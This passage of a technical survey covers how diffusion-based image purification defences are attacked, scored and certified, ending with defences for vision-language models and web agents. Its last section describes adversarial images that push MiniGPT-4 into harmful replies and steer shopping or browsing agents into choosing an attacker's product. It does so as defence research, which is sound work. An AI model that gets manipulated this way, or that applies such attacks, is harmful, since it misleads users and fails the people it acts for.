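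At a budget of 8/255, the strongest attack in *DiffHammer* reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 42.5% and its worst-of-ten accuracy to 22.7%. For 46.3% of images, some of the ten cleanings led to errors and others didn't. If each image is cleaned only once, chance determines whether these images count as correct or incorrect.

A cleaner can make an adversarially trained classifier less robust, and the drop is larger when the attacker can retry. Wang, Fu and colleagues placed DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier that alone had scored 60.0% under attack. With DiffPure added, accuracy under the strongest attacks averaged 51.8%, and worst-of-ten accuracy was 35.2%. The classifier alone is deterministic, so repeated tries would leave its 60.0% unchanged.

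### How the DiffHammer attack works

An attack that averages gradients over many cleanings relies on the assumption that one perturbation can beat most of them. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails for diffusion cleaners, because different random draws can require different perturbations, so the gradients from those draws partly cancel. They designed their attack, DiffHammer, to focus on the largest group of cleanings that share a weakness.

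At each step, DiffHammer cleans the image ten times and computes the classifier's gradient at each cleaned version, which takes little compute because it leaves out the cleaner. From these gradients it estimates how likely each cleaning is to fail under a shared perturbation, and gives more weight to those more likely to fail. It then sends the weighted gradient back through one representative cleaning instead of all ten. PGD or AutoAttack uses the result to update the image. DiffHammer came close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps.

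Some of DiffHammer's advantage came from errors in the gradients used for comparison. When Kassis and colleagues reran the attacks with corrected gradients, the benefit of targeting vulnerable cleanings depended on the score. Against DiffPure, DiffHammer left worst-of-ten accuracy at 10.2%, compared with 17.2% for AutoAttack, but majority-vote accuracy was almost the same, at 38.3% and 39.5%. Against GDMP, the two attacks left about equal worst-of-ten accuracy, but DiffHammer did worse on the majority vote, leaving 25.4% accuracy compared with 16.8% for AutoAttack.

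Kassis and colleagues attribute the small differences in worst-of-ten accuracy to chance. That is doubtful for the 7-point gap on DiffPure, which is 18 of 256 images and more than twice its standard error. Attacking only a subset of cleanings could plausibly help the attacker when one misclassified cleaning is enough, but hurt when the attack has to win a vote across cleanings.

### More cleanings in DiffBreak

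Kassis and colleagues also varied $N$ in *DiffBreak*. They attacked 256 CIFAR-10 images, classified by a WideResNet-70-16, using AutoAttack for up to 100 steps at a budget of 8/255.

| Defence | $N$ | Worst of $N$ | Majority vote of $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% |
| DiffPure | 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% |
| GDMP | 1 | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| GDMP | 10 | 7.03% | 16.80% |
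| GDMP | 128 | 5.47% | 32.81% |

The attack averaged each gradient over 10 cleanings for $N=1$ and $N=10$, but over 128 for $N=128$. The better gradients should have helped the attacker, yet majority-vote accuracy still rose, and Kassis and colleagues take this as evidence that voting helps.

Cleaning the same attacked image more times cannot raise worst-of-$N$ accuracy. DiffPure's accuracy rises by one image out of 256 between $N=10$ and $N=128$, which is possible because the two attacks produced different images.

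The rows for $N=1$ may show results from the stricter 20-cleaning test described above, not from a single cleaning. Kassis and colleagues report exactly the same values, 35.16% and 8.59%, for the same classifier under that test, and two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

The choice of score made a similar difference on ImageNet. With a WideResNet-50-2 and eight cleanings per image, DiffPure's accuracy was 12.1% if a single misclassification counted as a failure and 29.7% by majority vote.

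### Does a lucky failure count?

Both Wang, Fu and colleagues and Kassis and colleagues count an attack as successful if any cleaning of the image fails, because an attacker can resubmit the image. Du and colleagues object to stopping an attack at the first failure, since that failure may be due to an unlucky random draw. In *DiffBreak*, the attack checks $N$ cleanings at every step and stops as soon as one fails. With $N=10$ and 100 steps, it can check up to 1,000 cleanings. Even if each cleaning independently had only a 0.1% chance of error, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 would be 0.63.

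Du and colleagues separate the attack from the scoring. Their procedure in MEFA has four stages:

1. Run the attack for its full number of steps, without stopping at the first error.
2. Save one attacked image per original: the last one for PGD, or the one with the highest loss for the version of PGD used in AutoAttack.
3. Clean each saved image 50 times with new random draws.
4. Average the classifier's scores over the 50 cleanings and take the class with the highest average.

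Using the AutoAttack version of PGD on 510 CIFAR-10 images, they measured 42.75% accuracy for DiffPure, compared with 45.69% when they cleaned each saved image once. They also reran DiffAttack and scored its saved images the same way. Accuracy was 61.57%, compared with 46.88% in the DiffAttack paper. The two DiffAttack tests used different images, so the rule for counting failures may not explain the whole gap.

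Averaging over more cleanings can raise or lower a defence's accuracy. It moves the prediction for each image towards the answer that most cleanings give, so accuracy rises when most images are usually classified correctly and falls when most are usually misclassified. Under PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, going from one cleaning to 50 raised DiffPure's accuracy from 70.0% to 77.7%. Under the per-pixel budget of 8/255, the same change lowered accuracy slightly, from 43.5% to 41.8%.

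This suggests another reason for the increase in majority-vote accuracy in *DiffBreak*. A vote of ten is noisy, and an attack that checks it at each of 100 steps has many chances to stop on a vote that is wrong by chance. A vote of 128 varies much less, so some of the increase from 39.5% to 47.7% may come from fewer such stops. Du and colleagues avoid these stops by testing saved images.

The two sides disagree less about DiffPure than their headline figures suggest. When they combine many cleanings into one answer, Kassis and colleagues get 39% to 48% and Du and colleagues get about 42%, though they use different classifiers and attacks. They disagree about whether one error should count as a successful attack, which depends on what the attacker can do.

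An attacker who runs the cleaner on their own computer gains little from seeing one cleaning fail by chance, because the real system will use new random draws. They should finish the attack, choose an image, and submit it as many times as the system allows. An evaluator models this correctly by saving the chosen image and then testing it with fresh cleanings, whether they report an average, a worst of $N$ or a vote. Counting failures during the attack is appropriate only if the attacker submits every intermediate image to the real system, which means up to 1,000 submissions for ten cleanings at each of 100 steps.

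### Fixed and known random draws

Liu and Wei argue that even an attack averaged over many cleanings has the wrong target, because it targets the average of many random systems while the evaluator tests only one. They therefore used the same random draws for the attack and the test. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy under PGD was 71.9% with fresh draws, 59.3% with fresh draws and averaged gradients, and 23.7% with fixed draws. Liu and Wei regard only the 23.7% as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to misleading gradients.

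*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) treats this as a separate threat model, the "Deterministic White-Box" setting, in which the attacker knows the random values that the defence will use. Knowing them gives the attacker a real advantage. If $c(\delta,r)$ is 1 when the defence is right for perturbation $\delta$ and random draws $r$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\min_{\delta} c(\delta,r)\Big]\;\le\;\min_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[c(\delta,r)\big].$$

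On the left, the attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the random draws, while on the right the attacker chooses it before seeing them. Even a perfect attacker may do worse without seeing the draws, so the gap between 59.3% and 23.7% may not all be due to bad gradients. For the same reason, 23.7% isn't an upper bound on robust accuracy for a system that uses fresh, unpredictable noise.

Lucas and colleagues propose removing the randomness by reusing the same noise. Their fixed-noise version of DiffPure kept 67% accuracy under attack, compared with 88% for the random original. But 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked images, so their attack was probably too weak to test either version. They also treated the initial noise as DiffPure's only source of randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* found that the standard sampler's accuracy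 dropped sharply only when the attacker knew the random draws in both the noising and denoising stages.

Fixing the noise stops an attacker from succeeding through repeated attempts, but one who learns the noise can tailor the attack to it. Keeping the noise secret helps somewhat. In Liu and Wei's tests, 77.4% of images were still classified correctly when perturbations made for one set of noise draws were used against another, though an attack averaged over many draws would do better.

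### Matching the score to the deployment

The right score depends on how the system produces its answer and how often an attacker can try:

| Deployment | Score |
|---|---|
| One cleaning, one try | Average over $N$ |
| One cleaning, at most $M$ tries | Worst of $M$, estimated from at least $M$ cleanings |
| One cleaning, unlimited tries | Worst of $N$ for the largest affordable $N$, as an upper bound |
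| Vote over $N$ cleanings | Majority vote with the same $N$ |
| Average of scores over many cleanings | Expected classifier with the same number of cleanings |

For a system that cleans once and allows one try, average accuracy over repeated cleanings is a better score than accuracy on a single cleaning because it measures the same thing with less noise. Kassis and colleagues criticise the average because it mixes errors on individual cleanings with the robustness of whole images. That criticism is fair if attackers can retry, but not if each image gets only one answer. The expected classifier can mislead when the system cleans only once. The 77.7% that Du and colleagues found under the Euclidean budget applies to a system that averages 50 cleanings, while users of a system that cleans once would get about 70%.

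Limited retries apply to face recognition at a locked door, for which Wang, Fu and colleagues give an example with five attempts. If $k$ of $N$ cleanings led to errors, an unbiased estimate of the chance that the defence survives $M$ tries is

$$\binom{N-k}{M}\Big/\binom{N}{M},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $M$ cleanings that contain no error. With 2 errors in 20 cleanings, the estimate for five tries is 0.55. Wang, Fu and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimate exists when $N$ is smaller than $M$. The obvious alternative, raising the observed success rate to the power $M$, then overstates robustness on average. In the extreme case of a single correct cleaning, it predicts that the image will survive any number of tries.

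Kassis and colleagues give spam, phishing and filters for child sexual abuse material as examples where attackers can retry without limit. In these cases, no finite number of cleanings can establish that a defence is robust. Even if an image is classified correctly after all 128 cleanings, its chance of error per try could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 30 tries.

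If attackers can retry, the evaluator should repeat a voting defence's whole vote and report the worst of $M$ votes, because each vote is also random. Wang, Fu and colleagues tested DiffSmooth, which cleans an image once, makes many noisy copies of the result and takes a vote among them. At a Euclidean budget of 0.5, it averaged 63.2% but scored 42.6% on the worst of ten. The vote can't correct a bad cleaning because all the copies come from the same cleaned image.

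### Sampling error on small test sets

Many papers on diffusion cleaners test only a few hundred images. For a measured accuracy $a$ on $n$ images, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} .$$

DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy of 39.45% on 256 images has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, or a range of roughly 33% to 45%. The 42.75% that Du and colleagues measured on 510 images has a margin of about 4 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points at this level of accuracy would take about 2,300 images.

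More cleanings remove only some of this uncertainty. If $q_i$ is the chance that the defence is right on image $i$, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[q_i(1-q_i)]}{N}\right).$$

The first term comes from the choice of images and doesn't depend on $N$. The second comes from the random draws and shrinks as $N$ grows. Du and colleagues measured the effect of randomness by running three trials on the same 60 images:

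| Cleanings per image | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 5.36 points |
| 30 | 55.00% | 58.33% | 60.00% | 2.55 points |
| 50 | 55.00% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 1.67 points |

With one cleaning, the three trials differed by as much as 10 points. With 50 cleanings they agreed much better, but they all used the same images, so their agreement doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of images. A different set of 60 images could easily give a different result, because the margin of error for a sample of that size is about 12.5 points.

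The 8.3-point increase in DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy, from 39.45% to 47.72%, is within the margin of error for a difference between two independent samples of 256 images, which is about 8.6 points. Testing both settings on the same images allows a more sensitive comparison, based on how many classifications changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, but papers rarely publish these counts.

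The formula also fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. When the smooth attack in *DiffBreak* left none of 256 ImageNet images correctly classified, the formula gave a zero margin of error. An exact calculation puts the 95% upper limit on accuracy at about 1.2%, for that attack and that way of choosing images.

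## Provable robustness and what it costs

Certified accuracy measures robustness without an attack. It is the share of test images that a system labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the label. If $g$ is the defended classifier and $R_i$ is the size proved for image $i$, certified accuracy at size $r$ is

$$\mathrm{CA}(r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i)=y_i \ \text{ and }\ R_i\ge r\big].$$

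Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. The true value lies between them if both refer to the same system and the same set of perturbations. An image without a certificate may still be robust, because the certification method may have failed to prove it.

### Randomised smoothing

The standard method for large networks is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee. The system makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most common label:

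$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p$ be the probability of the most common label. If $p$ is above one half, no change to the image with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so the certified radius is about 0.64.

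The proof considers the worst possible classifier. When an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds still overlap. Among all classifiers that give the top label to a share $p$ of the old cloud, the worst one gives it to a share

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the new cloud. In the example, a shift of 0.5 can lower the top label's share from 0.90 to 0.61 at worst, and it takes a shift of 0.64 to bring it down to one half. The argument uses nothing about the classifier except $p$, so it holds for a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from $p$ alone.

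### Certifying and predicting

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it. It classifies 100 noisy copies to choose a label, then 100,000 new ones to count how often that label appears. It computes a lower confidence limit on $p$ from this count and uses the limit in place of $p$ in the formula for the radius. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. The chance that it returns too large a radius is at most 0.1%.

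The votes over cleaned copies described in the previous section leave out this bound on $p$, so they guarantee nothing.

More copies give a tighter limit. When 90% of the copies get the same label and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.55 with 1,000 copies and 0.63 with 100,000. The number of copies also caps the radius, because even a unanimous vote can't prove that $p$ equals 1. With $n$ copies and an allowed error of $\alpha$, the cap is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$:

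| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius ($\sigma=0.5$, $\alpha=0.001$) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

Adding more noise raises the cap but destroys detail that the classifier needs.

Predicting a label takes far fewer copies than certifying it, because the system only has to find the most common label, not measure how common it is. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image and 0.15 seconds to predict its label from 100 copies. Those predictions were 65% accurate, and the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%.

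A developer can certify a set of test images once, publish the certified accuracy, and then run only prediction on new images. But an operator who wants a guarantee for each incoming image has to certify every one.

Certified accuracy doesn't measure how often a system that predicts from few copies would abstain under attack. The certificate applies to an ideal vote over unlimited copies. An attacker who stays within the radius can't change the winner of that vote but can narrow its margin. In the worked example, a shift of 0.5 could leave the top label with 61% of the votes. If the rest all go to one other label, the top label needs at least 67 votes from 100 copies to meet the 0.1% error limit, so the system would usually abstain.

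### Denoised smoothing

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids this training by cleaning each noisy copy before classifying it. The proof still holds because the cleaner and classifier together form a single function $f$.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the cleaner. They process each copy as follows:

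1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image.
2. Find the diffusion time $t$ at which the model expects this much noise, by solving $\sigma^2=(1-\alpha(t))/\alpha(t)$, and multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha(t)}$.
3. Call the diffusion network once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate.

DiffPure's usual CIFAR-10 setting corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.17 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, whereas the lowest $\sigma$ that Carlini and colleagues used was 0.25. The larger difference is that their method calls the network once, compared with about a hundred times for DiffPure.

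A single call to the network gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture. The usual chain of random steps gives a sharper one but can add false details that change what the picture shows, and classifiers did worse on these images than on the single-call ones. A more advanced sampler, which adds no randomness, did better than a single call. At $\sigma=1$ on CIFAR-10, it raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8% and another's from 50.8% to 54.0%. But it used 35 network evaluations per copy, and each certificate needs thousands of copies.

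On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, using 10,000 noisy copies per image. The best earlier result was 57%. The system classified 82.8% of unattacked images correctly, so the guarantee held for most of these.

### ImageNet results up to 2026

Later work has mostly adapted the classifier to the diffusion model's mistakes. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) introduces FT-CADIS, which trains the classifier on cleaned images but leaves out those whose content the diffusion model seems to have changed. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues search for noise that the diffusion model handles badly and train the classifier on the resulting images.

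| Method | Test images | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (no cleaner) | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| FT-CADIS | 1,000 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a margin of error of almost 9 points and is not clearly better than the 71.9% for FT-CADIS. Progress since 2022 is easier to see at larger radii. FT-CADIS gained about 10 points at a radius of 2.0, on a sample of the same size.

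Each figure in the table comes from the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single system achieves a whole row. The version of Carlini and colleagues' system with $\sigma=0.25$ certifies 71.1% at radius 0.5 but nothing at 1.0, which is above its cap. The version with $\sigma=0.5$ certifies 54.3% at 1.0 but only 67.8% at 0.5. A defender has to choose one noise level or use more compute to run several.

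Some networks provide certificates without any sampling. Their design limits how fast the output can change with the input, so the gap between the top two scores gives a certified radius after a single pass. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Their best network certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of this type, but this is still well below the best smoothing results.

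Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because a small share of its certificates may be wrong, and that reducing this share takes many more samples. But in a typical case, with 90,000 votes out of 100,000, reducing the allowed error from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same samples shrinks the radius by less than 1%. A more serious problem is that smoothing needs thousands of network calls per image.

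### Euclidean radii and per-pixel budgets

Most certificates from smoothing limit the Euclidean length of the change, whereas most tests of cleaners limit the change to each pixel value. If an attacker changes all $d$ values of an image by the same amount $\epsilon$, the Euclidean length is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A radius $r$ therefore guarantees protection against every per-pixel attack only up to

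$$\epsilon=\frac{r}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers per-pixel changes of up to 0.009, or about 2.3/255. Covering the usual test budget of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74. Even at the smaller radius of 1.5, no CIFAR-10 result collected in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* exceeds 30.4%.

The difference is much larger on ImageNet. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers per-pixel changes of 0.33/255, less than one step on the 0–255 scale. Covering the usual budget of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1. The largest radius Hedayatnia and colleagues report for ImageNet is 3.0, at which they certified 29% of images.

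These conversions assume the worst case for the certificate, in which the attacker changes every value by the full budget. A Euclidean certificate also covers concentrated changes that a per-pixel budget forbids. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 steps or 100 pixels by 25 each. A certified accuracy of 65% at a radius of 0.5 and an accuracy under attack of 45% at 8/255 therefore don't show which defence is more robust.

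Comparing results with the same Euclidean budget is more useful. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 63.8% of images with a Wide-ResNet fine-tuned on cleaned images. Du and colleagues measured 77.7% for DiffPure under PGD with the same budget, averaging the scores from 50 cleanings. DiffPure may be more robust, but a better attack could lower its score, while the certified 63.8% is already a lower bound.

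### Network calls per certificate

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Cohen and colleagues' method would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. This is one reason most papers certify at most 1,000 images.

Using a diffusion model makes each copy slower to process. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second on an A100, so the 100,000 copies for one certificate took about two minutes. For ImageNet, they report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. This is probably the time for the whole batch, in which case the 10,000 copies for one certificate take about 8 minutes. If it is the time for each copy, they take more than four hours.

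Several methods reduce the number of copies, for example by stopping once the estimate is precise enough or by using fewer copies for easy images. Two methods from 2026 replace most of the sampling with a prediction that takes little compute.

Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict from the clean image how the classifier would label its noisy copies. They subtract a safety margin, set using images held out from training, and convert the result into a radius. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 points of the sampled version's. After about 100,000 images, the surrogate has saved more computation than it took to build.

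The guarantee in *RRISE* assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which isn't true of images that an attacker has altered. A certificate on a clean image guarantees that the smoothed classifier's label is stable for nearby images, but the surrogate may still give an attacked version a different label.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) presents ProxC, a method designed to remain valid under attack. It accepts or rejects each image using one noisy copy and a threshold set on held-out images. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, it accepted 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for smoothing with 2,000 noisy copies. If ProxC runs full smoothing on the images it rejects, the share rises to 72.4%.

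| Method | Network calls per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,100 | Each image, at most 0.1% chance of error |
| Carlini and colleagues, ImageNet | about 10,000 to each of two networks | Each image, with high probability |
| ProxC with full smoothing as a fallback | 829 on average | Average over images |
| ProxC alone | 51 | Average over images |
| *RRISE* | 1 | Average over unaltered images |
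| *LipNeXt* | 1 | Each image, no sampling error |

ProxC uses 50 calls to choose the label and one for certification. Its guarantee is much weaker than that of ordinary smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues allow up to 5% of all inputs to be approved with a label that an attacker has changed. If the system approves 56% of inputs, up to about 9% of its approvals could be wrong, and the operator can't tell which ones.

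### Are small certified radii useful?

Kassis and colleagues set certified defences aside in *DiffBreak*, objecting that the guarantees cover only small Euclidean changes, need thousands of samples per input, and miss changes that people can't see but that exceed the certified radius. The figures above support the objection about size, especially for ImageNet. The size limit matters because an attacker can make larger changes, and their smooth attack on DiffPure had no limit on Euclidean length.

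The main argument for certificates is that better attacks can't overturn them. A certified accuracy of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 will remain a valid lower bound, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. The re-evaluations described above show that empirical results for cleaners have been much less stable. But certificates are most useful when the threat is a small change to the image, and they can't replace attacks that test larger or smoother changes.

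The objection that certification takes too much compute is weaker when evaluating a defence than when deploying it. The corrected attack on DiffPure described above, with 10 steps and 128 cleanings per gradient, takes about 128,000 network calls per image, not counting backward passes, compared with 100,000 for a CIFAR-10 certificate.

Certifying every image is impractical for most services, but they can still predict without certifying. Predicting by a vote over 100 noisy copies, each cleaned with one diffusion call, takes about as many diffusion calls as a single DiffPure cleaning. It also takes 100 classifier calls instead of one, but the copies can run in parallel, while DiffPure's steps must run in sequence.

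## Cleaning images for vision-language models and agents

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and produces text. Developers use these models to describe pictures, answer questions about them and, as agents, operate websites from screenshots. A cleaner can process images before they reach such a model, just as it can for a classifier. But the model's output isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, so evaluators need another way to decide whether its response to an attacked image is correct.

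### Scoring answers, refusals and actions

Evaluators often score image descriptions with CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches captions written by people. CIDEr scores can exceed 100 because they are not percentages. For questions about images, evaluators compare the model's answer with several people's answers and can give partial credit.

Some attackers alter an image so that the model answers harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Evaluators count the replies that break the model's rules. In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 40 harmful requests to MiniGPT-4. It gave 16 rule-breaking replies with an ordinary image, 24 with an attacked one, and 14 when their cleaner, DiffCAP, processed the attacked image first. The cleaner's result should be compared with the 16 replies given with the ordinary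 image. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on this count, so evaluators should also test the model on harmless requests.

For agents, the outcome to measure is an action. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) studies a dishonest seller who alters the photo of one product in an online shop. The attack, PRAC, increases the share of the model's attention that goes to that photo. The agent sees five products and has to buy one. The attack succeeds if the agent names the seller's product or clicks inside its box, and runs without a clear choice don't count. The agent picks the seller's product about 20% of the time even when the photo is unaltered, so a defence doesn't need to bring attack success below that level.

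An attack can change an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, compared several attacks on the web agent SeeAct. An attack aimed at the agent's written reasoning made it click the attacker's item in 14.5% of cases, compared with 90.0% for an attack aimed at the few words that the software converts into a click. Because the first attack usually fails anyway, a defence tested only against it would look strong even if it didn't work.

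### Defences that remove what the model needs

Han and colleagues also tested simple filters against their attack, which had a budget of 16/255:

| Filter | Correct on unattacked pages | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| Blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Random noise up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The strongest noise halved the attack's success, but the agent made the wrong choice on four in ten unattacked pages. Another defence replaced the short labels the agent uses to pick items, such as "A", with random six-character codes. Attack success on shopping tasks fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, mostly because the agent could no longer select anything reliably, and its accuracy on unattacked pages fell from 100% to 15.9%.

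This damage is measured as the drop in accuracy on unattacked inputs when the defence is applied. The drop is 41.5 percentage points for the strong noise and 84.1 for the random codes.

How much cleaning harms performance on unattacked images depends heavily on the task, and reading text is especially sensitive. DiffCAP is designed to limit this harm by adding only as much noise as each image needs. It adds noise in small steps and, after each step, uses CLIP to turn the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. When two successive embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, it stops adding noise, and a diffusion model removes the noise.

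Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP and DiffPure with LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. Accuracy on unattacked images was 37.1% without a defence, 28.3% with DiffCAP and 20.9% with DiffPure. An attack on the undefended model with a budget of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero, but accuracy was still 28.9% with DiffCAP and 22.2% with DiffPure. With both cleaners, accuracy was at least as high on attacked images as on unattacked ones, so the drop from 37.1% came from the cleaning itself. On VQAv2, a more general set of questions, cleaning unattacked images reduced accuracy by only 4.2 points with DiffCAP and 7.2 with DiffPure.

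Averaging over tasks can hide such losses. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) compared defences for LLaVA-1.5 by averaging two CIDEr scores and two accuracies. One earlier defence, listed as Freq, lowered TextVQA accuracy from 48.6% to 35.7%, a relative drop of more than a quarter. Its average fell by less than 6%, from 80.7 to 76.0, because the CIDEr scores are much larger and dominate the average.

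SmoothShift blurs the image slightly and then shifts, rotates or rescales it. The model processes an image in square patches, and Chen and colleagues found that moving an attacked image by a few pixels weakened the attack much more than moving it by a whole patch. SmoothShift lowered accuracy on clean TextVQA images by 2.8 points. Accuracy on images attacked at 4/255 rose from 10.9% to 42.4%, though the attack was made on the undefended model.

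### Comparing cleaners at matched clean cost

Turning up the strength of almost any filter can make it look more robust, but it also does more damage. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* therefore compares defences that lower success on unattacked images by similar amounts. For each simple filter, it uses the setting with the largest drop in success that does not exceed the diffusion cleaner's.

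The study's protocol, AgenticPure, gives two tasks to an agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. One is answering TextVQA questions. In the other, the agent sees a shop page of 960 by 540 pixels with five product photos and has to pick the product named in the search box. A grey-box attacker alters the photo of one of the other products.

The shop attack used perturbations of up to 64/255, which are easily visible, but two annotators still identified the altered products at least as well as the originals. The attacker optimised the perturbations to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur, because websites often process uploaded photos. Without a defence, the agent chose the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages.

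The main cleaner, Divide-and-Conquer (DC), adds more noise where the model pays most attention. Its official version calls the diffusion network 200 times in sequence, while the study's fast version, DC-4, calls it four times. The table shows how much cleaning lowers performance on 200 clean pages and the share of the 60 attacked pages on which the agent chose correctly, with 95% intervals.

| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Correct under attack |
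|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 85.0% [76.7, 92.5] |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% [28.3, 51.7] |
| Colour depth of 3 bits | 3.0 | 40.0% [28.3, 51.7] |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 8/255 | 2.5 | 33.8% [22.9, 45.0] |
| JPEG, quality 10 (not matched) | 7.5 | 68.3% [56.7, 80.0] |

The matched filters gave little or no protection. The undefended agent could have been right on at most 23 of the 60 pages (38.3%), and the best matched filter scored 40.0%.

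The matching is approximate, because the drop in score on clean pages is a noisy measurement with only 200 pages. JPEG lowered the score by 3.5 points at quality 90 but by 3.0 at quality 60, although stronger compression should do more damage. The conclusion doesn't depend on an exact match, because no simple filter at any setting beat the 68.3% of JPEG at quality 10. The gap also appeared on 273 new pages (83.2% for DC-4 and at most 44.0% for the matched filters) and with a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (78.3% and at most 28.3%).

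The robustness seems to come from the amount of noise, not from how DC distributes it. Without the attention mask, DC-4 scored 3.3 points lower, which could easily be chance. SSNI, which estimates how much noise each image needs, kept 56.7% of choices correct, while a fixed noise level that reduced performance on clean images by the same amount kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimate hardly changed when the photo was attacked, because a smooth, visible perturbation looks like ordinary picture content. DiffCAP, which also adapts to the image, kept only 31.7%. It did better against the smaller changes it was designed for, scoring 60.6% on TextVQA at 8/255, compared with 22.8% without a defence and 87.6% for DC-4.

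Cleaning only the unimportant parts of a page doesn't help either. Agents in the shop task depend on the product photos, and on TextVQA they depend on a few strokes of text. An attack confined to the text succeeded on 64% of images, but one confined to an equal area elsewhere succeeded on 5%. Cleaning these important parts also causes the accuracy loss on unattacked images. A stronger version of DC-4 lowered accuracy as much when it cleaned only the product photos as when it cleaned the whole page.

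### Resizing, readouts and waiting time

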